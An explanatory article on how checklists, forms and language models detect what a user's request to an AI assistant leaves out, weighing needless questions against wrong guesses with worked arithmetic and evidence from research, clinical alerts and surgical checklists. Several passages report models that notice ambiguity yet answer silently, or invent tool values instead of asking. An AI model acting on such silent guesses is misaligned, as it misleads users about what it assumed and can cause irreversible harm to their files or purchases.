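# Detecting what a request leaves out: checklists and forms compared with language models

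## What a request can leave out, and how a check can be wrong

People who hand a task to an AI assistant seldom write down everything the task needs. They leave out facts they take for granted, limits they didn't think of, and sometimes the goal itself. A colleague given the same instruction would fill some of these gaps from experience and ask about others. An assistant built on a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce answers) must also choose which gaps to fill and which to ask about, and the choice matters more once the software can act. An *agent* is a language model with tools that let it search, send messages, and pay for or delete things. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that assembles the model's input and runs its tools.

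An *underspecified request* omits or leaves unclear something needed to do what the person wants. Developers can check for this before the work starts in two broad ways. They can have a program compare the request with a predefined list, as when a booking website requires a date before the user can continue, or they can have a language model judge whether anything in the request is unclear. Both methods can miss an incomplete request or interrupt a complete one with a needless question.

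### Missing information and ambiguity

The request "Book me a flight to Boston next Friday" doesn't name a departure airport. This is *missing information*, a needed item that the request does not state at all. The request does state a date, but "next Friday" is an example of *ambiguity*, wording that allows two or more reasonable readings. On Monday 7 December 2026, it can mean the 11th or the 18th. The Christian Science Monitor's *Schedulers stumble over what 'next' week means* explains that some speakers count from the current day and others from the end of the current week. The later date is usual in Scotland, Northern Ireland and much of the United States, and the earlier one in southern England, though not every speaker follows the local habit.

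Missing information is harder to notice than ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that the competing readings of an ambiguous request are present in its words, whereas a missing fact leaves no trace, and a model can answer confidently by assuming a value it never asked about. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) took a question about using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsil operation, and removed the mention of the operation. The result was still a fluent question about managing bleeding. A research agent's answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score against the original question's marking scheme fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A specialist might have asked where the patient was bleeding, but the wording gives little reason to.

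Ambiguity can hide too, though. Someone who has only ever used "next Friday" one way will read it as a plain date.

Researchers distinguish ambiguity from underspecification in different ways. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, reserve "underspecification" for missing information. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) uses the word for both missing components and undetermined references. Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025), in *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, count missing context as a kind of ambiguity. Their survey lists "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?", which lacks a year, among its ambiguous questions. So two papers that report how well models detect "ambiguity" may have tested different abilities.

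Whether a request has a gap also depends on its context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a query underspecified when the query and its context together are not enough to determine which actions the person intends. If the assistant's records include the traveller's home airport, the same flight request has one fewer gap. A check that uses only the request's wording will therefore prompt the person for information the system already has.

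### Goal, context and constraint

A request can have gaps in its goal, its context or its constraints, the three types that *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses to test agents. The *goal* is the result the person wants, including what counts as finished. The *context* is the facts needed to achieve that result, such as which people, files, places or sources are involved. A *constraint* is a limit on how to achieve it, such as a permission, a budget or something the agent must leave alone. Each can be missing or ambiguous.

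The flight request has a known form because airlines worked out long ago what information a booking needs, but no such form exists for the request "Clean up the old files on the shared drive."

| Type of gap | "Book me a flight to Boston next Friday" | "Clean up the old files on the shared drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One way or return? A paid ticket, or a few options to choose from? | Delete, archive or reorganise? Is the aim free space, or a drive people can find things on? |
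| Context | Departure airport; which Friday; whether anyone else is travelling | Which folders; whether "old" means unedited, unopened or replaced by a newer version |
| Constraint | Highest acceptable price; whether the assistant may pay without approval; acceptable connections | Whose files are off limits; which records the organisation must keep; whether deletion has to be reversible |

For flights, much of the left-hand column is already written down in a search form. Duffel, a company that passes flight searches on to airlines, describes the form in *Offer Requests*, part of its technical manual. The form requires a list of passengers and a list of "slices", each with an origin, a destination and a departure date. Cabin class is optional. Checking the flight request against this form immediately reveals the missing airport.

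Checking a flight search form for empty required fields does not catch every omission. A one-way trip has one slice and a return trip has two, so a search with one slice is valid, and a traveller who forgot to mention the journey home gets a one-way fare. The limit on connections defaults to one, so a person who wanted a direct flight but did not say so may see flights with a connection. The form also has no field for a maximum price.

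Nothing comparable exists for the shared drive. An organisation could write a form for file deletion, and some have retention rules that cover part of this, but "clean up" may not mean deletion. Whoever chose the form would already have decided what the phrase meant, which is the question that most needs asking. Such requests are common in maintaining software systems. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built a test from 69 such jobs, many of them deletions. Some versions of the instruction refer to "the old one" or "the stale config" when several objects fit the description.

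### Omissions that do no harm

Every request omits countless things, most of which do not matter. A request to book a flight, for example, does not mention the seat fabric. A detector that flagged every omission would flag every request, so a definition of a gap has to specify which omissions count.

Pu and colleagues test whether missing information matters by deleting one or two pieces from complete tasks and running agents several times on what remains. If every run fails, they call the deletion *outcome-critical*. If some runs succeed but the runs end in different states, it is *divergent*. If every run reaches the same successful result, it is *benign*, since the agents could work out the missing piece. Among 233 shortened versions of office tasks, they found 146 outcome-critical deletions, 54 divergent and 15 benign. Those proportions are weak evidence of how common each kind is in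 everyday requests, because the procedure favoured deletions that a model had rated as important and hard to guess. The labels also depend on the agents used, and agents that guessed better would turn some divergent cases into benign ones.

The remaining 18 versions had become different tasks. In the paper's example, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 is cut down to a request for all users. The shorter request is complete, so an agent can carry it out perfectly and still fail the person who had an age range in mind. No check that reads only the request could detect the omission. The forgotten return flight is a similar case. Only knowledge from outside the request can reveal the omission, such as a habit of this traveller or a rule that every booking needs a return date or an explicit "one way".

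### Two kinds of check

A *fixed check* uses questions written before the request arrives. In the strictest version, these questions are the fields of a form. Each field is a *slot*, a named item that the task needs, such as a date or a destination. The *schema* is the written definition of the form, or of a tool that an agent can use. It lists the slots, the values each may take, and which slots are required. During a conversation, the harness keeps a *form state*, a record stored outside the model's text that shows which slots are filled, empty or confirmed. A *gate* is a rule in code that blocks an action until certain conditions are met, such as no required slot being empty.

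A *checklist* is a looser tool, a fixed list of questions about every request of a given kind, such as whether it specifies what should happen to the files, which folders are meant and who owns them. Code, a person or a model can answer the questions.

A *language model's judgement* needs no list, so nobody has to foresee the gap. The model reads the request, along with whatever else the harness supplies, and decides whether anything is unclear enough to raise. But people can't inspect in advance what the model will look for, and it may flag a request on one occasion and let the same request through on another.

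Working systems combine forms and models, which makes the two hard to compare. Any check involves deciding which items the request needs and whether the request supplies them. Suppose a model reads the flight request and fills in the form, and code then looks for empty slots. The schema determines which items are needed, but the model mostly determines whether they count as supplied, because the code checks only what the model wrote down. If the model turns "next Friday" into 11 December, the code finds the date slot full and accepts the request without detecting that the date was ambiguous. A developer reading the logs wouldn't see the problem either, because the form would appear to have worked as designed.

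The guardrail in She et al. divides the work in a similar way. Before an agent's tool call goes through, a language model answers three fixed questions: whether the tool suits the request, whether each value passed to the tool traces back to something in the context, and whether the context supports only one interpretation. A proper description of a check therefore has to say which part decides what, because calling the check a "form" or a "model" leaves that open.

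### Four outcomes and two rates

A request either has a real gap or holds enough to proceed correctly, and a check either stops it or lets it through. That gives four outcomes: a gap caught, a gap missed, a *false stop* (halting to ask when the request was already sufficient) and a correct go-ahead. Here are invented counts for 200 requests, 80 of them with a real gap:

| | Check stops the request | Check lets it through |
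|---|---|---|
| Real gap (80 requests) | Gap caught: 60 | Gap missed: 20 |
| Complete request (120 requests) | False stop: 18 | Correct go-ahead: 102 |

The *detection rate* is the share of real gaps that the check flags, which in the table is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The *false-stop rate* is the share of complete requests that it flags, which is 18 out of 120, or 15%. Both are needed because a check can reach a detection rate of 100% by stopping every request, or a false-stop rate of zero by stopping none. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missed gaps from false stops. The check in the table is right 162 times out of 200, or 81%, but a check that never stopped anything would be right 120 times, or 60%, without catching any gaps. None of these figures measures how much harm each error does, and wrongly deleting a folder is plainly worse than asking an unnecessary question.

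Models can differ widely on the two rates. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) reports a test in which ten models, all now well behind the current ones, judged whether each of 1,000 questions was ambiguous. Human annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous. Most of the models flagged a majority of those 575, often 60 to 80%, but they also flagged many clear questions. GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 10% of the clear questions (its false-stop rate), but it caught only 15 to 27% of the ambiguous ones. It is hard to say which pattern makes the better check without knowing how much harm each kind of error does.

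In the same experiment, when Su and Cardie simply gave the models the questions to answer, the models nearly always answered. Even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. A model that can recognise a gap when asked about it therefore works as a check only if something asks it and something acts on the reply.

Wen and colleagues sort an agent's responses to a gap into Ask, Assume and Unaware. In Ask, the agent asks the person a question. In Assume, it makes a *stated assumption*: it fills the gap with a guess and says so, which lets the person correct it. In Unaware, it proceeds with no sign of having noticed the gap, and the person receives a *silent assumption*, a guess that nobody mentioned. The label "Unaware" may be inaccurate for some of these cases, since Su and Cardie's models could often recognise an ambiguity and still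 answered as if there were none, though the effect on the person is the same.

*Characterization and Detection of Incompleteness and Ambiguity in Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* defines incompleteness and ambiguity by the sequence of messages in a conversation. According to the paper, these definitions can sort existing datasets but cannot serve directly as detectors. A later correction may reveal a gap in the request, but a check has to produce a result before anyone has written that correction.

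### Gaps the person cannot fill yet

An assistant that notices a gap in a request can sometimes fill it by asking. A traveller who leaves out the departure airport, for example, knows it and can supply it in one word. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) observes that people seldom recall or state all their preferences at the outset. A question can bring out many of the missing ones.

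A request can also leave out a preference that the person has not formed yet. The person who wants the shared drive cleaned up may feel that it is a mess but have no view on how it should be organised. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, distinguish preferences a person has not expressed from those the person has not formed. In their example, a writer who wants an essay with a "unique tone" cannot say which tone, and finds out only after rejecting one draft as too emotional and another as too distant. *DimSteer* (2026), which describes a writing tool, draws on the psychologist Paul Slovic for the related idea that people often form preferences on the spot from the options in front of them, and can recognise what they want before they can name it.

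Kim and colleagues tested this with simulated users who could express a wish only after the model had raised it or shown an example of it. They instructed a small Llama model and a small Qwen model to help users discover what they wanted. The Llama model mainly asked clarifying questions, and the share of wishes uncovered in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. The Qwen model offered concrete options, and its share in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. The experiment's design partly determined these results, because the simulated users could not answer open questions, though that difficulty will be familiar to most people who have tried to brief a designer.

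It is unclear how often real gaps are of this kind. Wen and colleagues collected 203 pairs of first and final queries from three junior researchers who had rephrased a question after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 pairs, the final query included information missing from the first. It added limits on scope in 45% of these pairs, precise terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%, and some pairs fell into more than one category. But the junior researchers had read at least one answer before rephrasing, so we can't tell from the logs whether they knew the missing information all along or learned it from the answer.

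The distinction changes what a check should do after it stops. If the airport slot is empty, the check should ask which airport. For the shared drive, Ji and colleagues' results suggest treating the target and the intention separately. Their agents asked more often as the reference to the target grew vaguer, since an agent that can see several candidates can ask which one the person means, but they asked less often when the intention was at its vaguest. The person can answer "Which folders?" now but may not know how to answer "What should the drive look like afterwards?" An agent is likely to get a much better reply to that second question if it lists the files it would archive before moving any.

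## Weighing a needless question against a wrong guess

An assistant that finds a possible gap in a request can ask about it or fill it with a guess. A question takes up the person's time even when the answer wasn't needed. A guess does no harm if it is right, but a wrong one can cause anything from a repeated search to a lost archive. To choose sensibly between them, a designer has to measure the time lost to questions and the damage from wrong guesses on a common scale.

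### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is wrong, *r* the chance that the person's answer would correct a wrong guess, and *c* the loss from asking. *L* and *c* must be in the same unit, such as money or minutes of the person's time.

If the assistant guesses, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the person pays *c* every time, and the loss still occurs when the guess would have been wrong and the answer fails to repair it. The expected cost of asking is therefore *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. This is less than *pL* exactly when

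*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Invented figures for the flight to Boston show when to ask. The traveller's records suggest a departure airport, with a 5% chance of being wrong. Asking a question counts as a loss of 1, and the answer always settles the matter. If the assistant is only going to list flights, a wrong airport means a second search, which counts as a loss of 2. Asking would prevent an average loss of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, which is less than 1, so the assistant should guess. If it is about to buy a non-refundable ticket, the loss might be 200. Asking would then prevent an average loss of 10, so the assistant should ask, even though it is no less sure of the airport than before.

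The best guess is the one with the lowest expected loss, which isn't always the most likely reading. Suppose there is an 80% chance that "clean up the old files" means delete them and a 20% chance that it means archive them. Archiving files that the person wanted deleted is a loss of 1, and deleting files that the person wanted to keep is a loss of 100. Deleting then has an expected loss of 20, and archiving has an expected loss of 0.8. If asking a question is a loss of 1, the assistant should archive the files without asking, even though the person probably wanted them deleted, because a safe default can remove most of the loss that a question would prevent.

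Decision theorists call the left-hand side of the rule the *value of information*. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and lists recent applications to language models, including agents that must choose values to pass to their tools. The general version allows any number of readings, actions and answers. Write *V*(*b*) for the expected value of the best available action under the agent's current beliefs *b*. For each possible answer *y* to a question, the agent works out what it would believe afterwards, *b<sub>y</sub>*, and what its best action would then be worth. The value of the question is the average over the answers, minus the value of acting now:

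VoI = Σ<sub>y</sub> P(*y*) *V*(*b<sub>y</sub>*) − *V*(*b*)

When there is one guess that is either right or wrong, acting now has an expected value of −*pL*, and acting after the question is answered has an expected value of −*p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The difference is again *prL*.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models do this calculation during a conversation. The model lists what the person might want and gives each possibility a probability. It proposes a few multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, simulates the answers, re-estimates the probabilities after each one, and asks the best question only if its value exceeds the penalty for asking. In one test the models had to identify an animal, worth 1 point, or diagnose a disease, worth 10. With a small penalty per question, the method scored 14.14 points, against 11.49 for the best version of a rule that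 ignored these stakes and kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. Across all tasks and penalties, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

The researchers describe their method as parameter-free, but someone still had to decide to value a diagnosis ten times as highly as an animal and how large a penalty to put on each question. A deployed assistant isn't given those numbers. The probabilities are also only the model's estimates, and a model that gives no probability to the right reading will assign no value to asking about it.

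### Questions that change nothing

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a question. On a flight where passengers can't choose seats, asking "Aisle or window?" would remove some uncertainty about the traveller but make no difference to the booking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a general condition under which information cannot have positive value, which is that the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, what it has authority to do, or how its actions compare. The condition includes authority because "Yes, go ahead" can permit a purchase without adding any fact about it.

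*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests the same distinction. Its assistant asks only when the best question it can generate, after a penalty for asking, is worth more than the best immediate action. The paper compares this assistant with a variant that picks whichever question removes the most uncertainty. The tasks in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) are optimisation problems in which a person knows facts missing from the records. A solver calculates how much each missing fact could change the best decision, so nobody has to judge whether a question was worth asking. This works because the problems have exact solutions, whereas a request such as "clean up the old files" has none.

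The repair chance *r* is easy to forget because it seems obvious that the user's answer would help. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) separates two reasons for a wrong answer. A model asked "Who won the US Open?" may not know which event the person means, which a question can settle. Or it may not know who won, in which case asking only delays the wrong answer.

Their experiments show how much *r* can vary. A helper model given every possible reading wrote both the clarifying questions and the matching answers, so the questions were about as good as they could be. With these, GPT-3's accuracy at choosing translations of ambiguous sentences rose from 50.0% to 85.8%, a net repair of about 72% of its errors. On factual questions it rose from 51.8% to 61.8%, a net repair of only about a fifth. The simple rule assumes that an answer never spoils a correct guess, but the smallest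 Llama 2 model got worse at the translations after clarification, falling from 50.0% to 43.2%. These models are several generations old, and current ones should use an answer better, but an *r* of 1 is still an assumption to test.

The burden of asking, *c*, also depends on when the question arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites studies of office work in which the damage from an interruption depended on its timing, and people needed time to recover from a badly timed one. A question that arrives while the traveller is still typing takes only a few seconds. If it arrives an hour later, the traveller may be in a meeting, and the fare may go up while the agent waits.

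### Stating the assumption and carrying on

An assistant can also make a stated assumption, such as "I've searched from Manchester; tell me if you're leaving from somewhere else." The person doesn't have to reply before work continues. If the guess is wrong, the harm depends on whether the person notices in time and how hard the mistake is to correct.

The expected loss from stating an assumption is *n* + *p*[*sk* + (1 − *s*)*L*], where *n* is the loss from reading the note, *s* is the chance that the person spots a wrong assumption, and *k* is the loss from undoing and redoing the work. The table compares this with the alternatives, using invented figures: a 20% chance of a wrong guess (*p*), a loss of 20 (*L*), a loss of 1 for a question that always works, and a loss of 0.1 for reading the note.

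| | Undoing costs 1; person spots 90% of errors | Undoing costs 1; person spots 50% of errors | Nothing can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent assumption | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Stated assumption | 0.68 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Question | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If nothing can be undone, a note stating the assumption only lets the person learn of the damage. Stating the assumption is the best of the three options if the mistake is easy to reverse and the person will probably notice it. Reversibility alone is not enough, as the middle column shows.

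The best choice also depends on *p*, the chance of a wrong guess. With the other figures in the left-hand column unchanged, a silent guess is best when *p* is below about 0.6%, a stated assumption is best from there to about 31%, and a question is best above that. If nothing can be undone, stating an assumption is never the best choice, and the assistant should guess silently below 5% and ask above it. *Proactive Service Agents* makes the related point that its own options (asking, assisting and acting) need not form a sequence in which every step is used.

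A designer can often make an agent's actions reversible. The agent can move files to a folder that the system empties after 30 days instead of deleting them, or save an email as a draft instead of sending it. In many cases that seem to need a question, the agent can then act on its guess and leave a note that the person will read while the action can still be undone.

The direct evidence on stated assumptions is less encouraging. Wen and colleagues compared research agents that stated an assumption with agents that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Answers with stated assumptions lost more quality in three of the four kinds of shortened query. Stating an assumption probably didn't cause the larger loss. The researchers suggest that the gaps agents notice may be harder to guess. They also scored only the first answer, so the results leave out any benefit from users correcting a stated assumption.

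A note stating an assumption doesn't improve the guess. Where the note appears must also matter, because someone who reaches the assumption on page nine of a research report has already spent the time the note was supposed to save.

### The better detector depends on the loss

The same arithmetic can compare two detectors. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 requests have a real gap. Each question carries a penalty of 1, and every answer repairs the gap. A missed gap carries an average penalty of *L*, allowing for guesses that turn out right. A form has a detection rate of 60% and a false-stop rate of 5%, and a language model has rates of 80% and 30%.

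| | Form | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps missed | 80 | 40 |
| Questions about real gaps | 120 | 160 |
| Questions about complete requests | 40 | 240 |
| Total cost | 80*L* + 160 | 40*L* + 400 |

The model misses 40 fewer gaps than the form but asks 240 more questions, so their total losses are equal when *L*, the loss from a missed gap, is 6. If *L* is 2, the total is 320 for the form and 480 for the model. If *L* is 10, the total is 960 for the form and 800 for the model. Two organisations with the same test results could therefore be right to buy different detectors, because a missed gap may do more harm to one than to the other.

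Neither detector is worth using when *L* is very low or very high. When *L* is below about 1.3, never asking has a lower total penalty than using the form. When *L* is above 15, asking everyone a question has a total penalty of 1,000, which is lower than the model's because the model still misses 40 gaps. Many systems already show everyone a confirmation box for payments and permanent deletions.

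The crossover at 6 also depends on how common gaps are. If *g* is the share of requests with a gap, the two detectors break even at *L* = 1 + 1.25(1 − *g*)/*g*. When gaps are rare, the model makes more false stops on complete requests and prevents fewer losses. The loss has to exceed about 12 for the model to be the better choice when 10% of requests have gaps, and about 4 when 30% do.

### How often people leave something out

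Yijia Shao, Dora Zhao and colleagues at Stanford University analysed 249,834 conversations from the usage data of the AI company Anthropic. According to Illingworth's newsletter article about the study, *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That* (2026), they found friction in 49.7% of the conversations. Users caused 19.4% of the friction, mostly by saying too little, and the model caused 38.6%. Most often both contributed, with the user asking vaguely, the model guessing and both building on the guess.

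Those percentages are probably shares of the conversations with friction, which would make the mixed cases the largest group, at 42%. On that reading, users alone caused trouble in about 10% of all conversations, and users and model together in about another 21%. An omission would then have led to visible trouble in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations. This estimate is rough, relies on a second-hand account, and leaves out every gap that the model filled correctly and every wrong guess that nobody noticed. The study excluded agentic tools, so it provides no rate for requests to book, send or delete things.

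Most of what people leave out of a request causes no trouble. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators were given complete instructions to reproduce through a chat interface, and they conveyed everything only 34% of the time. The other 66% includes cases where the omission made no difference, so 66% would be a poor value for *g*.

Illingworth also quotes the Stanford study's finding that users reworked and criticised the model's output more as the stakes rose, except in the highest-stakes category, where they did so less and concentrated on understanding it. If users respond the same way to a note about an assumption, they will be less likely to correct a wrong one when the loss is greatest.

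### What needless questions do to people

So far, each question has counted as a burden of 1, no matter how many came before it. But if needless questions teach people to answer carelessly, each one also makes later questions less useful. The best evidence on this comes from hospitals, where prescribing software has interrupted doctors with warnings for decades.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined the records of two hospitals in Riyadh. The decision support software produced 4,446,730 alerts over two and a half years, and doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Nearly 80% of the alerts warned of a duplicate drug. A doctor who prescribed nine milligrams of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, as tablets of different strengths could set off several of these warnings.

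Ignoring an alert is often correct. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 79% appropriate. But they judged 35 of the 74 drug-allergy overrides in the sample inappropriate, so doctors were also dismissing useful warnings. The 79% doesn't describe all 4.2 million overrides, because the reviewers took similar numbers from most alert types, and only 37 of the 307 were overrides of duplicate warnings.

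The software also prompted doctors for a reason for each override. In 38% of cases the doctor chose the menu entry for giving no reason, and in another 43% "physician approved override", which means only that the doctor had overridden the alert. Doctors typed 13,461 free-text entries, 68% of which were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

A high override rate could mean that too many alerts have made doctors careless, or that most of the alerts are wrong. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested the first explanation more directly, using records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an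 earlier one about the same patient that year. The number of patients they saw made no difference. The study was observational, so differences between clinicians or their patients may explain some of the effect.

Researchers disagree about whether people get used to alerts over time. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding as becoming automatic. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review, cites a study of two large medical centres where overrides of allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Ancker and colleagues looked for a decline in responses to six newly introduced reminders and found none. Their evidence suggests that the problem is volume and repetition, which a designer can do more about than the passage of time.

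People should be more patient with a clarifying question than with an alert. An alert challenges a decision that an expert has already made, whereas a good question asks for something only the user knows, in order to do what the user wants. An override rate of 95% for alerts therefore doesn't predict how often people would dismiss an assistant's questions. The effect of repetition seems more likely to carry over, because few people like being asked twice for the same detail, such as their departure airport.

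Even a modest drop in how carefully people answer can reverse the comparison between the form and the model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people who face the model's 400 questions answer the necessary ones carelessly 30% of the time, while people who face the form's 160 answer properly. Of the 160 gaps that the model detects, 48 go unrepaired, and its total becomes 88*L* + 400, which is more than the form's 80*L* + 160 at any loss. The model can do better than the form only if more than three-quarters of the answers to its necessary questions repair the gap.

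### Required fields and false answers

A form that can't be submitted until every field is filled has a similar weakness. Décieux, Mergener and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys*, randomly assigned 625 German university students to three versions of a questionnaire about relationships and sex. One version let them skip questions, another required an answer to every question, and a third required an answer but offered "prefer not to answer". At the end, the researchers asked the students how many questions they had not answered honestly.

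| | Free to skip | Forced to answer | Forced, with an opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted dishonest answers | 20.7% | 24.3% | 13.0% |
| Tried to skip a question | 36.1% | 39.0% | 16.9% |
| Abandoned the survey | 13.7% | 14.1% | 9.0% |

Forcing students to answer raised admitted faking only slightly compared with letting them skip. Faking was much lower in the group given an opt-out. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of students who gave up or in results on test items that told them which answer to select. The study therefore gives fair evidence for offering an opt-out, but weak evidence that forcing an answer by itself makes people lie.

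These students were answering intimate questions for a stranger's research, and a false answer had no consequences for them. A traveller who invents a return date may have to fly on it. But someone who wants to see a price before settling their plans has a reason to type any date the form will accept. The form then records the slot as filled, and the code can't distinguish that date from a real one. An option such as "not decided yet" would keep the gap visible but leave it unfilled.

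### Completed checklists and completed checks

Surgery has tested the checklist on a larger scale than any other field. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, including the patient's identity, the site of the operation and known allergies. The team confirms them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, measured what happened when eight hospitals introduced it. David Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, did the same for 101 hospitals after a provincial policy encouraged them to adopt a surgical checklist.

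| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Design | Before and after, no comparison group | Before and after, no comparison group |
| Size | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 109,341 procedures before, 106,370 after |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

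Neither of the Ontario changes was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which is compatible with a useful benefit but not with a reduction close to the halving in the earlier study. A review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, covers the Ontario results and other mixed ones. In one American programme, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, while infections across all specialties barely changed.

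Neither study was randomised, so other changes at the hospitals could have exaggerated or hidden the checklist's effect. Besides the checklist, each of the eight hospitals had a local leader, support from its management, training, and a full-time data collector, and each learned where its own practice was weak before it began. The proportion of patients who received all six tracked safety measures rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. Because the hospitals introduced the checklist together with the effort to make people use it, the study can't separate their effects.

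Staff can also mark a checklist complete without doing everything on it. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, watched video of 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating theatre, where a nurse ticks off a 28-item version on a computer. The records showed 89% of the items as done, but the video showed that staff had carried out 47%. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked some of the others silently. Silent checking can't explain the whole gap, though, because the records also showed the final stage as done in 93% of operations, while the video showed it in 80%. It is unknown whether the same thing happened in Ontario, but it would help to explain the result there.

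Software removes one of these failures. Code that runs a checklist before an agent deletes files presents every item every time, but it can't make a person read an item before clicking "confirmed". The danger in Copenhagen therefore applies more to items that a person ticks than to items that code can verify. Someone in a hurry may answer yes to "Have you checked who owns these folders?" without having checked. Code that looks up the owner of each folder, and blocks the deletion if any belongs to someone else, doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

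## How a form check tracks what has been said

Looking up a folder's owner before deleting it works because somebody decided in advance which fact the deletion depends on and where to find it. A form check for a conversation also relies on someone choosing the required facts in advance and listing them in a schema. After each message, the harness compares the form state with the schema and blocks the action while any required fact is missing.

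### The loop

The harness first chooses a form, because booking a flight requires different facts from cancelling one. It extracts values from the person's message, assigns them to slots, and validates each one, for example by checking that a date hasn't already passed. It marks each slot as filled or empty, finds the first required slot that is still empty, and sends the person the schema's question for that slot. It processes the reply in the same way. Once every required slot is filled, the harness repeats the form's values to the person and runs the action only if they confirm.

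```
form    = choose_form(request)
state   = new_state(form)        # slots start empty, or at a default
message = request

loop:
    for each (slot, value) in extract(message, form):
        if value is allowed for slot:  state[slot] = value
        else:                          state[slot] = EMPTY

    gap = first slot that is required and EMPTY
    if there is a gap:
        message = ask(question for gap)
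    else:
        message = ask("Shall I go ahead with this?", state)
        if message is "yes":
            run_action(state)
            stop
```

One message may supply several values or none. If `extract` finds two possible dates in "next Friday", the slot stays empty because it needs exactly one allowed value, and the question can offer both dates. A working version also needs a limit on attempts and a way to cancel, since a person who keeps answering "no" at the end would never leave the loop.

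Choosing the form and extracting the values take some understanding of language, and a language model can do both in a modern assistant. The other steps are ordinary code, which always gives the same result for the same state.

### From GUS to agent protocols

In *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trace the method to GUS, a travel-planning program that Daniel Bobrow and colleagues described in 1977. They call the form a *frame*, a collection of slots that each take a set of possible values. Lecture slides from Stanford University show a frame for flights in which every slot has a type and a question. For example, the origin slot takes a city, and its question is "What city are you leaving from?" According to the slides, Amazon's Alexa roughly follows the GUS design.

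W3C's *Voice Extensible Markup Language (VoiceXML) Version 2.0* (2004) made the loop a published standard for telephone services. It calls the loop the *form interpretation algorithm* and divides it into three phases. In the select phase, the program finds the first field without a value. In the collect phase, it plays that field's question and listens. In the process phase, it fills in the answer and runs any further checks.

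One of the standard's examples takes a credit card number. If the caller has said "American Express" and the number doesn't have 15 digits, the code empties the field and asks again. When every field is full, the program reads the details back, then submits them if the caller says "yes" or empties the whole form if the caller says "no". Another example, a weather service, accepts a city and a state in one sentence and then asks only for whatever the caller left out.

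In current agents, the form is often a tool's schema, which lists the values the tool accepts and marks the required ones. The harness can reject a call that lacks a required value. But the model writes all the values at once, and it may invent one instead of asking the user.

The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, added a way to request information from users, called *elicitation*, in its June 2025 version. The program that provides a tool can pause and send a schema to the user's application, which can turn it into a form. An example in the protocol's Ruby toolkit collects contact details and marks name and email address as required.

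The person can accept, decline or cancel. Declining means refusing, while cancelling covers a closed window or a page that failed to load, so the program can reasonably ask again later. The Model Context Protocol requires applications to let people review and change their answers before sending them, and recommends that both sides check the answers against the schema. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects agents to code editors, uses the same three replies. There, an unexpected value invalidates only its own field.

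Elicitation handles the asking and the validation, but the tool's developer still has to decide when to send a form and what to put in it. The forms are deliberately simple, with fields for text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list. Duffel's flight search takes a list of any number of journey legs, which doesn't fit these fields, so a developer would have to send a form for each leg or set a maximum number of legs. The developer also may not use a form to collect a card number, because the protocol sends people to a separate web page for payment details and passwords.

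### The flight request, turn by turn

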